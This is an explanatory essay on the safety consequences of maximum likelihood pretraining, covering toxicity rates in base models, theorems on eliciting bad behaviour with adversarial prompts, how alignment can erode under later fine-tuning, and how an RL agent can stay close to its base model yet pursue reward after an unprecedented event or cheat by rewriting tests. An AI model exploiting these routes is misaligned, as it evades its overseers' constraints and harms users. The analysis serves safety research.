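# Alignment consequences of replacing maximum likelihood as the pretraining objective

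## What maximum likelihood asks of a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build the well-known ones in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the network to an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in the manner of its training data. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT by training it further on sample answers, on people's preferences between answers, and with reinforcement learning. Nearly every base model has had the same pretraining objective, maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network so that it assigns the training text as high a probability as possible.

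Web text includes harassment, propaganda and instructions for fraud, and maximum likelihood trains a model to predict all of it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) took this as a reason to look for other objectives. Researchers have since tried or proposed many alternatives, including losses that discount surprising text, losses computed on the model's own output, labelling bad passages, and removing them. To judge any of these, we need to know both how strongly maximum likelihood pushes a model towards producing harmful text and how strongly it pushes the model towards being able to predict it, because these pressures differ enormously in size.

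### The log loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these conditional probabilities along a document $x$ gives the probability of the whole document:

$$q(x) = \prod_t q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it and repeats.

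Write $p$ for the distribution the training documents come from. Maximum likelihood minimises the log loss, also known as cross-entropy:

$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log q(x)\big]$$

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web. Its loss on C4 text it had not trained on was 2.40 nats per token, about the same as the loss from assigning equal probability to eleven possible tokens at every step. At that rate, the total loss on a 500-token document is about 1,200 nats.

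Minimising this loss is the same thing as minimising a particular measure of the gap between data and model, the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL. Splitting the logarithm shows why:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = L(q) - H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, the average of $-\log p(x)$. It does not depend on $q$, so any change to the model that lowers the log loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount. The divergence is zero only when $q = p$, so the ideal outcome of maximum likelihood is a model that produces each kind of text as often as it appears in the data. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) gives a practical reason for measuring the gap in this direction: within a broad family of divergences, forward KL is the only one whose gradient requires only samples of the data.

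A finite corpus only approximates $p$. A model that matched the corpus exactly would only reproduce its text and give zero probability to any new sentence. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that real networks generalize because they represent similar contexts in similar ways, so evidence about one context informs predictions in others that never occurred in training.

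### Why nothing gets zero probability

As the model's probability $q(x)$ for a document in the data approaches zero, $-\log q(x)$ grows without limit, and a single such document with $q(x) = 0$ makes the whole loss infinite. By contrast, putting probability on text that nobody would write raises the loss only because it leaves less probability for other text. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as smoothing, in which a trained model behaves like the true distribution mixed with a small amount of a nearly uniform distribution over the entire vocabulary.

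The infinite penalty is only part of the story, because the usual output layer could not produce a zero anyway. The network computes a score $z_v$ for each token $v$ and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$q(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A softmax model computes each token's probability from the exponential of its score. Exponentials are always positive, so every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, has some probability. This holds whatever loss the developers used to train the model, so a different objective can make a harmful document very improbable but can't reduce its probability to zero.

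Getting true zeros takes a different output layer. In *Sparse Text Generation*, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) replaced softmax with entmax, which gives low-scoring words a probability of exactly zero. They also had to replace the log loss, which would become infinite if a word that actually occurs had zero probability. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) applies sparsemax, a close relative of entmax, during generation. Deployed systems commonly use a cruder method and sample from a truncated distribution, such as the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. All of these methods remove tokens for being improbable in context, so they can still produce an insult that fits the conversation well.

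The two directions of KL also fail differently when a model cannot match the data exactly. The data has modes, which are regions where probability concentrates, such as recipes, legal judgments or forum quarrels. A mode-covering fit gives every mode some probability but also puts some on odd text in between. A mode-seeking fit matches one or a few modes well and misses the others. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the usual rule that forward KL is typically mode-covering, while reverse KL, which averages $\log q/p$ over the model's own samples, is often mode-seeking. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, illustrated the difference by fitting a single round bell curve to data from several. The forward-KL fit stretched over all the data and the empty space between the clusters, while two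 other criteria produced a curve that covered only one cluster. Which cluster gets dropped depends on its shape and size, not on whether its content is harmful.

### A corpus in which 3% of documents are harmful

Suppose 3% of the training documents are harmful, which is a realistic figure. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) estimate that 2.1 to 4.1% of pages in three large web collections are toxic, and that a further 3.4 to 10.6% discuss harmful subjects without promoting them. The estimate depends on the classifier. Using an older one that mainly detects rudeness and abuse, Welbl and colleagues give 0.6% for C4 and 4.3% for the data behind GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

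Let $H$ be the set of harmful documents, so that $p(H) = 0.03$, and let $q(H)$ be the share of harmful documents in what the model generates. The forward KL then splits exactly into three parts:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{p(H)\log\frac{p(H)}{q(H)} + (1-p(H))\log\frac{1-p(H)}{1-q(H)}}_{\text{the choice between harmful and harmless}} + \;p(H)\,K_{\text{harmful}} + (1-p(H))\,K_{\text{harmless}}$$

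$K_{\text{harmful}}$ is the KL between data and model among harmful documents alone, or in plain words how badly the model predicts the wording of a harmful document once it is in one. $K_{\text{harmless}}$ is the same for the rest. The part over the brace depends on nothing except how often the model produces harm, and its values are small:

| Harmful share of the model's output | Excess loss, nats per document |
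|---|---|
| 10% | 0.037 |
| 3% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.013 |
| 0.1% | 0.073 |
| 0.01% | 0.142 |
| 0.0001% | 0.280 |
| 0 | infinite |

The loss is lowest at 3%, the rate of harmful documents in the data. But a model that generated them at a thirtieth of that rate would have a loss only 0.07 nats per document higher, out of roughly 1,200. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.07 nats. The loss in the last row is infinite, but no softmax model ever reaches it.

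A model's loss rises much more if it cannot predict harmful text. Welbl and colleagues trained a second copy of their model on only the 22% of C4 documents with the lowest toxicity scores. On the most toxic test documents, its loss was 3.52 nats per token, against 2.62 for the copy trained on everything. On the least toxic documents, its loss was also higher, at 2.47 against 2.30, presumably because its training data was less varied. If that 0.17 difference is the general effect of less varied data, about 0.73 nats per token of the increase on toxic documents is specific to toxic text. That is 365 nats over a 500-token document, or about 11 nats per document averaged over a corpus in which 3% of documents are this toxic. This is on the order of 150 times the increase from almost never producing a harmful document.

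The small figure assumes that the model in effect determines once, near the start, whether a document will be harmful. A model that suppressed each offensive word separately, at every position, would add to its loss repeatedly. But a model can avoid harmful documents with little added loss, and Welbl and colleagues proved a general bound on the increase. If a filter rejects some of a model's samples but accepts every possible text with probability at least $\epsilon$, it can raise the loss per token by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$ for documents of $n$ tokens. With $\epsilon$ at 1% and 500 tokens, that is 0.009 nats. Theis and colleagues give an extreme example for images. If a model draws from a good generator 1% of the time and from pure noise the other 99%, nearly all its output is noise, yet its log loss is at most 4.61 nats per image higher than the good generator's. Differences between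 models are in the thousands of nats. A good log loss is thus very weak evidence about what a model tends to generate.

Base models should mostly stay near the 3%, because even a weak pressure is enough when nothing opposes it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of multiplying the probability of every text in some set by a factor $s$ and renormalising. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss equals in magnitude the gap between the set's total probability under the model and under the data. The paper applies this result to texts above a probability threshold, but the algebra works for any set, including harmful documents. Any gap therefore leaves a way to lower the loss, and gradient descent should follow it if the network is flexible enough to make that adjustment. When the model's harmful share is 0.1%, the slope is only 0.029. Maximum likelihood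 alone has no term that opposes this slope, but if one were added, it would not need to be large to outweigh it.

A model at the maximum likelihood optimum reproduces the rates in its training data. Real models roughly do so, mainly over short stretches. Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Toxicity data allow a cruder check. Welbl and colleagues report that at least one of 25 unprompted samples is toxic 16% of the time for their C4 model and 33% of the time for GPT-2. If the samples are independent, about 0.7% and 1.6% of individual samples are toxic, compared with 0.6% and 4.3% of the respective training documents. The model with more toxic training data produced more toxic samples, and the C4 rates are close, though the samples were only 20 tokens long, which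 may be too short for much toxicity to show. Long outputs are a separate problem because the model always predicts from genuine text during training but continues its own text during generation. Cao (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that generations grow more random per step as they lengthen, and that models of 70 billion parameters accumulate this error about as fast as models of half a billion.

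### Three meanings of "unsafe"

The split in the loss matters because people mean different things when they call a base model unsafe.

Propensity is how often the model produces harmful output under ordinary prompts and sampling. In the example it is $q(H)$, which maximum likelihood constrains only weakly. Korbak and colleagues measured propensity by drawing 4,096 samples from each model with no prompt and scoring them automatically.

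Elicitability is how easily someone can deliberately get harmful output from a model through prompts, repeated sampling or further training. Korbak and colleagues tested this separately, with an automated search for the prompts that drew the most harmful output from each model. A model's elicitability can differ greatly from its tendency to produce harmful output unprompted. For Welbl and colleagues' C4 model, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 tries was 16% with no prompt and 87% with a toxic prompt.

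The 3% example suggests why lowering propensity might do little here. A prompt is evidence about the kind of document being continued. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the continuation will be harmful are the model's prior odds multiplied by how much likelier the prompt is in harmful documents than in harmless ones. Cutting $q(H)$ from 3% to 0.1% divides the prior odds by about 31. A prompt that is 31 times likelier in harmful documents restores them, and a few well-chosen words can be enough. Theis and colleagues made the same calculation for their mixture of good images and noise. Given part of a real image, the mixture almost always draws the completion from its 1% component. Actual networks may not behave like ideal mixtures, so the calculation is a reason to suspect that lowering propensity would do little, but not enough to predict it.

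Hazardous knowledge is information in the model that would help someone cause harm, whether or not the model tends to volunteer it. In the decomposition it belongs with $K_{\text{harmful}}$, where maximum likelihood exerts the most pressure, and partly with $K_{\text{harmless}}$, since a chemistry textbook is a harmless document by most standards. Toxicity scores don't measure hazardous knowledge. The definition Welbl and colleagues used covers language rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion, so a polite recipe for a nerve agent would not count as toxic.

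### Objectives with and without a harm label

The log loss has no term for harm. Aboulalaâ makes the parallel point that it has no term for truth, because the score for a piece of text depends only on the probability the model gave it. The same is true of several proposed replacements. Reverse KL, adversarial training (in which a second network tries to tell the model's text from real text) and losses that discount surprising passages all use probabilities or the difference between real and generated text. They can treat harmful text differently only to the extent that it is rarer or harder to predict than other text.

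How hard a text is to predict is a poor proxy for its toxicity. Welbl and colleagues' standard model had an average loss of 2.62 nats per token on toxic documents, 2.30 on the least toxic ones and 2.87 on Wikipedia articles. The formatting of the Wikipedia test set may explain some of its higher loss, but on these averages, a rule that discarded the text with the highest loss would tend to remove Wikipedia articles before toxic documents.

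Other objectives use a harm label, which is a score or tag from a classifier, reward model or judge that rates how undesirable a passage is. Removing bad documents from the data also requires such labels, because someone has to decide which documents are bad. All five objectives that Korbak and colleagues compared with maximum likelihood used a score for each sentence or line of the training text, whether to drop the document, mark the passage, lower its probability or change its weight in the loss. Because these objectives rely on labels, they can act on harm directly, however probable or improbable it is, but they also inherit the labeller's mistakes. Mendu and colleagues had experts label a test set of 491 web pages. Perspective API, the classifier Welbl and colleagues used for their toxicity scores, caught 51% of the toxic pages, and a fifth of the pages it flagged were not toxic.

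## Does fitting harmful text make a base model unsafe?

The case against maximum likelihood runs in five steps:

1. Pretraining corpora contain harmful text.
2. A model that fits its corpus well produces harmful text as often as the context makes it likely.
3. Someone who is trying can elicit anything to which the model gives non-zero probability.
4. Post-training hides the tendency to produce harmful text but does not remove it.
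5. Developers should therefore replace the objective.

There is little dispute that pretraining corpora contain harmful text, though the rest of the argument is less certain. Keyword filters reduce this text less than one might expect. C4 and FineWeb both start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and drop pages with hateful or sexual keywords. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 3.9% of FineWeb pages were toxic, compared with 4.1% of Common Crawl pages. Sexual content fell from 2.2% to 0.9%, but pages promoting suicide, extreme dieting and other self-inflicted harm rose from 0.9% to 1.6%.

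### How base models continue harmful and harmless prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues made the best-known early measurement in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users linked to, cut each in half, and gave the first half to each model as a prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each, which Perspective API scored for toxicity. The table gives the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation.

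| Model | After a toxic prompt | After a non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 (small) | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web mode | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia mode | 82% | 44% |

GPT-3 had nearly the same results as the small GPT-2, despite having over a thousand times as many parameters. For non-toxic prompts, a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that 2.7% of individual continuations were toxic if every prompt were equally risky, and more than that if some prompts were much riskier than others.

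Many of the non-toxic prompts must also have come from sentences that turned toxic. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half the full sentences scored above 0.5, but only 22% of the prompts did. A model that sometimes completes these non-toxic prompts with toxic text, as the original writers did, is predicting well.

Later base models behave similarly. Mendu and colleagues tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,376 openings of web passages and had it continue each one for 200 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. Overall, 26.7% of the continuations were toxic. The rate was 76% after toxic openings and 12% after the others, and it varied little between models.

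The method raises these rates. Mendu and colleagues cut each passage at the point that maximised the risk of a toxic continuation. When the opening was toxic, they also judged the opening and continuation together, so a bland continuation could still count as toxic. Their labels are also strict. One continuation labelled toxic only alleges that microwave manufacturers are not interested in their product's effects on health.

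In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) report toxicity figures of about 20% after non-toxic prompts and 98 to 99.5% after toxic ones for the base versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They describe these as average toxicity scores, which can't be right, because the figures for toxic prompts exceed the same models' average maximum scores of 84 to 86%. The figures are more likely the share of prompts with at least one toxic output, as in the 2020 study.

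These measurements support the second step. The context largely determines how often a base model is toxic, and the rate is far from zero even when the context is mild. In a forum post about their paper, Korbak and colleagues point out that the most likely continuation of a prompt is often not the one a user wants. Language models tend to complete buggy code with more bugs and to agree with whatever opinion a prompt expresses. Better prediction does not fix these failures and sometimes makes them worse. Korbak and colleagues therefore call maximum likelihood "outer misaligned", meaning that even a model that achieved the objective perfectly would behave in ways people don't want.

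### From non-zero probability to an adversarial prompt

The third step has a theorem behind it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, suppose that a function $B$ scores every sentence for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then write the model's distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

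$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The bad part has some weight, so $\alpha > 0$.
- The bad part stays bad. After any prompt whatever, its expected score is at most $\gamma$, a negative number.
- The two parts are distinguishable. In text drawn from $P_-$, each new sentence gives on average more than $\beta$ nats of evidence that the text came from $P_-$ and not from $P_+$. Formally, the expected KL divergence from $P_-$ to $P_+$ on the next sentence exceeds $\beta$, however many sentences came before.

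Then for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof is a more careful version of the Bayesian calculation for the corpus with 3% harmful documents. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the model is continuing as $P_-$ are

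$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

An attacker samples the prompt from $P_-$. The log-odds of the bad part start near $-\log(1/\alpha)$ and rise by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average, so the odds are even after about $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences, and the bad part dominates soon afterwards.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, a post-trained model. Nobody knows how to extract a real $P_-$ from a network, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly as a substitute. Across the Llama models and behaviours they tested, they estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. For the chat model, the ratio of the two was about three sentences, and its behaviour turned bad at around that length. Adding the model's default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The agreement is encouraging for the theory, though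 a fine-tuned copy may be easier to imitate than whatever bad component the original model contains.

The theorem doesn't give a reason to reject maximum likelihood in particular, because softmax models give every text some probability whatever their training objective, and so all meet the condition $\alpha > 0$. If that were enough to make a model unsafe, models trained with any of the proposed replacements would be unsafe too.

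But giving harmful text non-zero probability is not enough, because the other two assumptions require something like a persistent bad character that the model can adopt. A softmax model gives some tiny probability to a line of abuse in the middle of a recipe. If the model would then return to the recipe, that line is not evidence of such a character, and a longer prompt of the same kind need not produce more abuse. A change of objective could therefore help by leaving the model without a coherent bad character.

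It could also help by making $\alpha$ smaller, but only an enormous reduction would make prompting much harder. Cutting $\alpha$ by a factor of a thousand adds $6.9/\beta$ sentences to the prompt an attacker needs, which is one or two sentences at $\beta = 5$. At the same $\beta$, forcing the attacker to write 200 sentences would require an $\alpha$ of around $e^{-1000}$. An attacker who instead samples repeatedly needs about $1/\alpha$ tries, so the thousandfold cut means a thousand times as many tries. Lower propensity therefore protects well against accidents and repeated sampling, but poorly against someone who writes good prompts.

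### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training makes a model much less toxic after ordinary prompts, but the model still often produces toxic text after toxic prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, post-training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's toxicity score from 20% to 3% after non-toxic prompts and from 99% to 63% after toxic ones. Mistral 7B's score fell from 22% to 5% and from 99.5% to 79%. Gehman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 48% to 23% after non-toxic prompts and from 88% to 59% after toxic ones.

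The mathematics of reinforcement learning offers one explanation. Developers usually give the model a reward $r(x)$ for each output and subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The penalty is $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the new model to the old one, averaged over the new model's own outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the optimum of this kind of training. With the penalty weight written out, it is

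$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A finite reward can shrink the probability of a harmful text but not remove it. And if two harmful texts get the same low reward, their relative probabilities remain exactly what pretraining made them. So in the ideal case, this training lowers the share of harmful output and leaves the model's ability to predict the wording of harmful documents untouched. That is a precise sense in which post-training can hide a tendency without removing what lies under it. Actual training never quite reaches the optimum, and it changes weights that harmful and harmless text share, so it may do somewhat more or less than the formula implies.

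Filtering can make harmful outputs much rarer while making them only slightly harder to elicit with a prompt. Suppose 3% of a model's outputs are harmful, and a filter samples four and shows the user the least harmful. The user sees harm only when all four are harmful, which happens less than once in a million times. Wolf and colleagues extended their theorem to this method, best-of-$n$ sampling, and found that it adds only $\log n/\beta$ to the length of the prompt needed to elicit harmful behaviour. For four samples and $\beta = 5$, that is less than a third of a sentence. They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the post-trained model than in the base model, and conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to elicit with a prompt.

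Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, go further and argue that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when someone trains them again. They call this elasticity. In their theorem, $D_1$ is a large pretraining dataset, $D_2$ a small alignment dataset, and $D_3$ an even smaller dataset that someone adds later. Writing $\gamma_i$ for a measure of how badly the model compresses dataset $i$, which is closely related to the log loss, and $l$ for $|D_3|/|D_2|$, they derive

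$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

Up to a constant factor, training on the new data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, where $k$ is the size of the pretraining corpus divided by the size of the alignment set. If the pretraining corpus is a hundred thousand times larger, the model should lose its alignment quickly, and before it loses what it learned in pretraining.

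The derivation assumes that the model compresses all three datasets at once, weighting each by its size, and that texts follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution. Actual training is sequential, and the latest data has far more influence than its size would suggest. Otherwise, a small alignment dataset could hardly change a model's behaviour. The theorem is best read as a suggestion about which behaviour is more fragile, and most of the evidence comes from the experiments.

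Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three successive points. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though on the safety dataset the difference ranged from only 0.3% to 17%. The later versions had already passed through the earlier states, which might make returning to them easier for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

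Ji and colleagues' other experiment gives stronger evidence of a return to pretrained behaviour. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training began safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The unsafe answers taught harm directly, so they could have caused the decline without any return to pretrained behaviour, but it is harder to see why they would have had more effect on models with more safety training. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models (Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (TinyLlama at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). These models are small by current standards, and Ji and colleagues note that they did not track the effect systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

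If pretrained behaviour is this durable, developers have a reason to get it right during pretraining. Korbak and colleagues use the name Fresh Start Hypothesis for the idea that learning good behaviour from the beginning is easier than unlearning bad behaviour later. Their experiments favour using feedback from the start, although they say they lack strong evidence that the hypothesis explains the results. Researchers working with 6.9-billion-parameter models have also found that some effects of the pretraining data survive post-training. Elasticity should also help safe models, since a model that learned good behaviour from trillions of tokens ought to drift back towards it. But a developer might get such a model by changing the data and keeping maximum likelihood, so elasticity alone is not a reason to change the objective.

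### Does the objective matter at all?

Korbak and colleagues think that fitting harmful text makes a base model unsafe. In their post, they argue that misaligned models are a less inevitable result of pretraining than researchers have assumed. They compare the problem to learning a good strategy from recordings of mediocre players. Imitation yields a mediocre player, but a learner that also sees the scores can work out which moves to copy. For language models, the scores would come from a harm label, and the objective would use them to determine which aspects of the text the model should imitate.

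One forum reader objected that a model trained to expect a world without toxicity is modelling a world that does not exist. The reader suspected that such a model might fail to recognise bad possibilities, and so have trouble steering away from them, and that its inner workings might be harder to reason about than those of a model that predicts text as it is. These concerns apply most to methods that delete harmful text or lower its probability. Korbak and colleagues prefer to label the text, so that the model still learns to predict all of it and people can still understand the model as a predictor of web text. Labels do not address another reader's objection, which was that base models are not agents and the serious danger comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. This reader argued that a better starting point helps but does not solve the main problem.

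A more radical objection is that the choice of objective hardly matters. Shah (2021), in *[AN #156]: the Scaling Hypothesis*, an issue of the weekly Alignment Newsletter, wrote that the training objective is relatively unimportant to a model's properties and the dataset much more important. A comment under the issue takes up this passage with the words "To elaborate on this more", and is evidently by Rohin Shah himself. It sets out the reasoning:

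- Strong capabilities require huge amounts of nearly free data, and pretraining is the only known way to use such data. Any competitive approach to alignment will therefore involve pretraining.
- For any reasonable objective, some dataset would produce an aligned model with no fine-tuning. One could, for instance, take an aligned model, generate text from it, and train a new model to predict that text.
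- Choosing an objective involves perhaps tens of bits of information, while the dataset contributes millions. Each data point constrains the parameters, and enough data points nearly determine them.
- So if developers do not control the dataset, any simple objective will give them roughly the same model.

Shah also concluded that one should not assume a language model is "trying" to predict the next word. Several other objectives, such as filling in masked words, could have produced much the same network, and each would suggest a different account of what the network is trying to do in unfamiliar situations.

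In reply, another commenter compared objectives to programming languages. Two languages can express the same programs, but some programs are much easier to write in one than in the other. Similarly, every reasonable objective might allow an aligned model, but some might make an aligned model far more likely. Shah agreed that his argument did not rule this out, but said he still thought the pretraining objective "basically doesn't matter for alignment".

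Counting bits is a weak guide to influence, since a single bit is enough to turn minimising a loss into maximising it. Shah allows for this by restricting his claim to reasonable objectives. He also makes an exception for a reward function that encodes all of human values, which hints at how his view and Korbak's could be compatible. Labelling every sentence of a corpus for harm adds information on the scale of the dataset. This is as much a change to the data as to the objective, and nothing in Shah's argument implies that it would have little effect. The argument does count against objectives that use only the original text. Proponents of such an objective would need to show that it changes which model training produces, and that the change favours safety.

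The earlier steps therefore don't justify replacing the objective. That would require showing that a specific replacement greatly reduces the weight or coherence of the model's bad behaviour, that the improvement survives later training, and that better data under maximum likelihood would not achieve the same thing with fewer resources.

### What closeness to the base model protects

There is also a safety argument for maximum likelihood. A base model predicts what people write, and people rarely write in ways that would lead to catastrophe. If reinforcement learning keeps the final model close to the base model, catastrophic behaviour should stay unlikely. Korbak and colleagues list this anchoring in human text as an advantage of predictive models.

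How much protection this gives depends on how far the model may move. Suppose the base model gives some event probability $p$ and the model after reinforcement learning gives it probability $q$. Then the KL divergence from the new model to the base model is at least

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

For an event with a probability of one in a million, a limit of 0.1 nats keeps $q$ below about 1.2%, one nat allows about 10%, ten nats allow 76%, and 13.8 nats allow certainty. These limits apply to the entire output. An agent that moves by only 0.01 nats per token accumulates 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is enough to make almost any single event certain. Closeness per token therefore guarantees little after heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks. Fluent text doesn't imply harmless plans either, since a coding agent can cheat by rewriting a test in ordinary code.

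Beneficial changes can also require little KL divergence. Completely removing a 3% harmful share takes only 0.03 nats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the maximum reward a model can gain for a given KL, and finds that best-of-$n$ sampling comes close to this limit on a safety dataset and a summarisation dataset. However, the limit assumes an ideal reward, and optimising a flawed one can produce the wrong behaviour with the same small KL.

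Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a deeper weakness that comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL, so the base model may give a little probability to things people would never do. After reinforcement learning, a model can stay very close to the base model and still do one of those things, which makes its KL divergence from actual human behaviour infinite.

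Cohen and colleagues study an idealised base model that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on shorter programs. For each hypothesis there is a variant that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximises reward. Describing the variant takes only a few more bits, and no training data counts against it, so it keeps a fixed fraction of the original hypothesis's weight. An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then pursue reward almost without restraint, while its total KL divergence from the base model stays at roughly those few extra bits. More training data barely helps. Some of the simple unprecedented events will occur in the added data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

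No real network is this idealised predictor, and the theorem shows only that a bad policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it. To test the concern in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. They also reject replacing KL with total variation distance, which is bounded, because a limit of 1% would let the agent give 1% probability to any action, including those that the base model completely rules out.

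In this argument, the danger comes from the probability that a predictor assigns to things nobody has done, so it would remain even if every harmful document were removed from the corpus. Cohen and colleagues propose a different base model that imitates a person and asks that person for help whenever it is uncertain what they would do. In theory this restores the protection, but the ideal version would take too much computation, and they had no practical approximation to test.

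## The value and the risk of broad coverage

Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for leaving out text that occurs in its data, so the model keeps rare good behaviour as well as rare bad behaviour. The good behaviour matters for later training because reinforcement learning reinforces the model's own responses when they earn a reward, and it cannot reinforce a response that the model never generates.

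Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) give a small example of this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained networks to give the parity of 50 bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even). A quarter of the training examples worked through the bits one at a time before giving the answer. The rest gave only the answer, which is extremely hard to learn from. After about ten million examples, the model's most likely output was still a short guess, right half the time. But a quarter of its random samples were worked answers, the same share as in the data, and those were correct. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from chance to 100% with very few further examples. In a simplified setting, they proved that the number of rounds of reinforcement learning needed grows only as $\log\frac{1-s}{s}$, where $s$ is the share of worked examples.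 A mode-seeking fit that kept only the most common kind of answer would have lost the worked answers, so reinforcement learning would have had none to make more frequent.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports the same dependence in larger models. Reinforcement learning brought a model to about 85% exact matches when the researchers had first trained it on the correct derivation for a problem. The same training stalled near 10% when it started from the unmodified base model, because that model rarely sampled the complete derivation.

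### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a precise measure of what a model leaves out. For a prompt $x$, let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ in the data and $q(y\mid x)$ its probability under the model. The coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of responses in the data that are at least $N$ times as likely there as under the model. Despite the name, lower is better, because these are the responses the model fails to cover. If a response has a probability of 5% in the data and 0.004% under the model, the ratio is 1,250, so the model misses that response at $N = 1{,}000$ but covers it at $N = 10{,}000$.

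The number $N$ corresponds to the number of attempts in best-of-$N$ sampling, where a reward function selects the best response. Suppose 10% of the responses in the data are correct, and the model underweights none of them by more than a factor of 100. Then at least 0.1% of the model's samples are correct, and 3,000 attempts will include a correct one at least 95% of the time. But if a task accepts only one response, and the model underweights it by a factor of $N$, that response has a probability of at most $1/N$, so $N/10$ attempts will include it less than 10% of the time.

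Chen and colleagues prove the general version. Compared with any policy that performs the task well, best-of-$N$ loses reward equal to that policy's $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, up to constant factors in the loss and the number of samples. In this sense, good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to do well. It is necessary only in the worst case, because on a particular task the model may reach the right answer by a route that is rare in the data. Chen and colleagues note that covering the final answers is enough when the reasoning doesn't matter.

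Nobody knows $p(y\mid x)$ for real text, so researchers cannot compute the coverage profile of an ordinary language model. *TailSFT* (2026) instead uses pass@$K$, the chance that at least one of $K$ samples is correct, with a large $K$. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a common finding with this measure is that models trained with reinforcement learning do better than their base models when $K$ is small, but the base models often catch up when $K$ is large.

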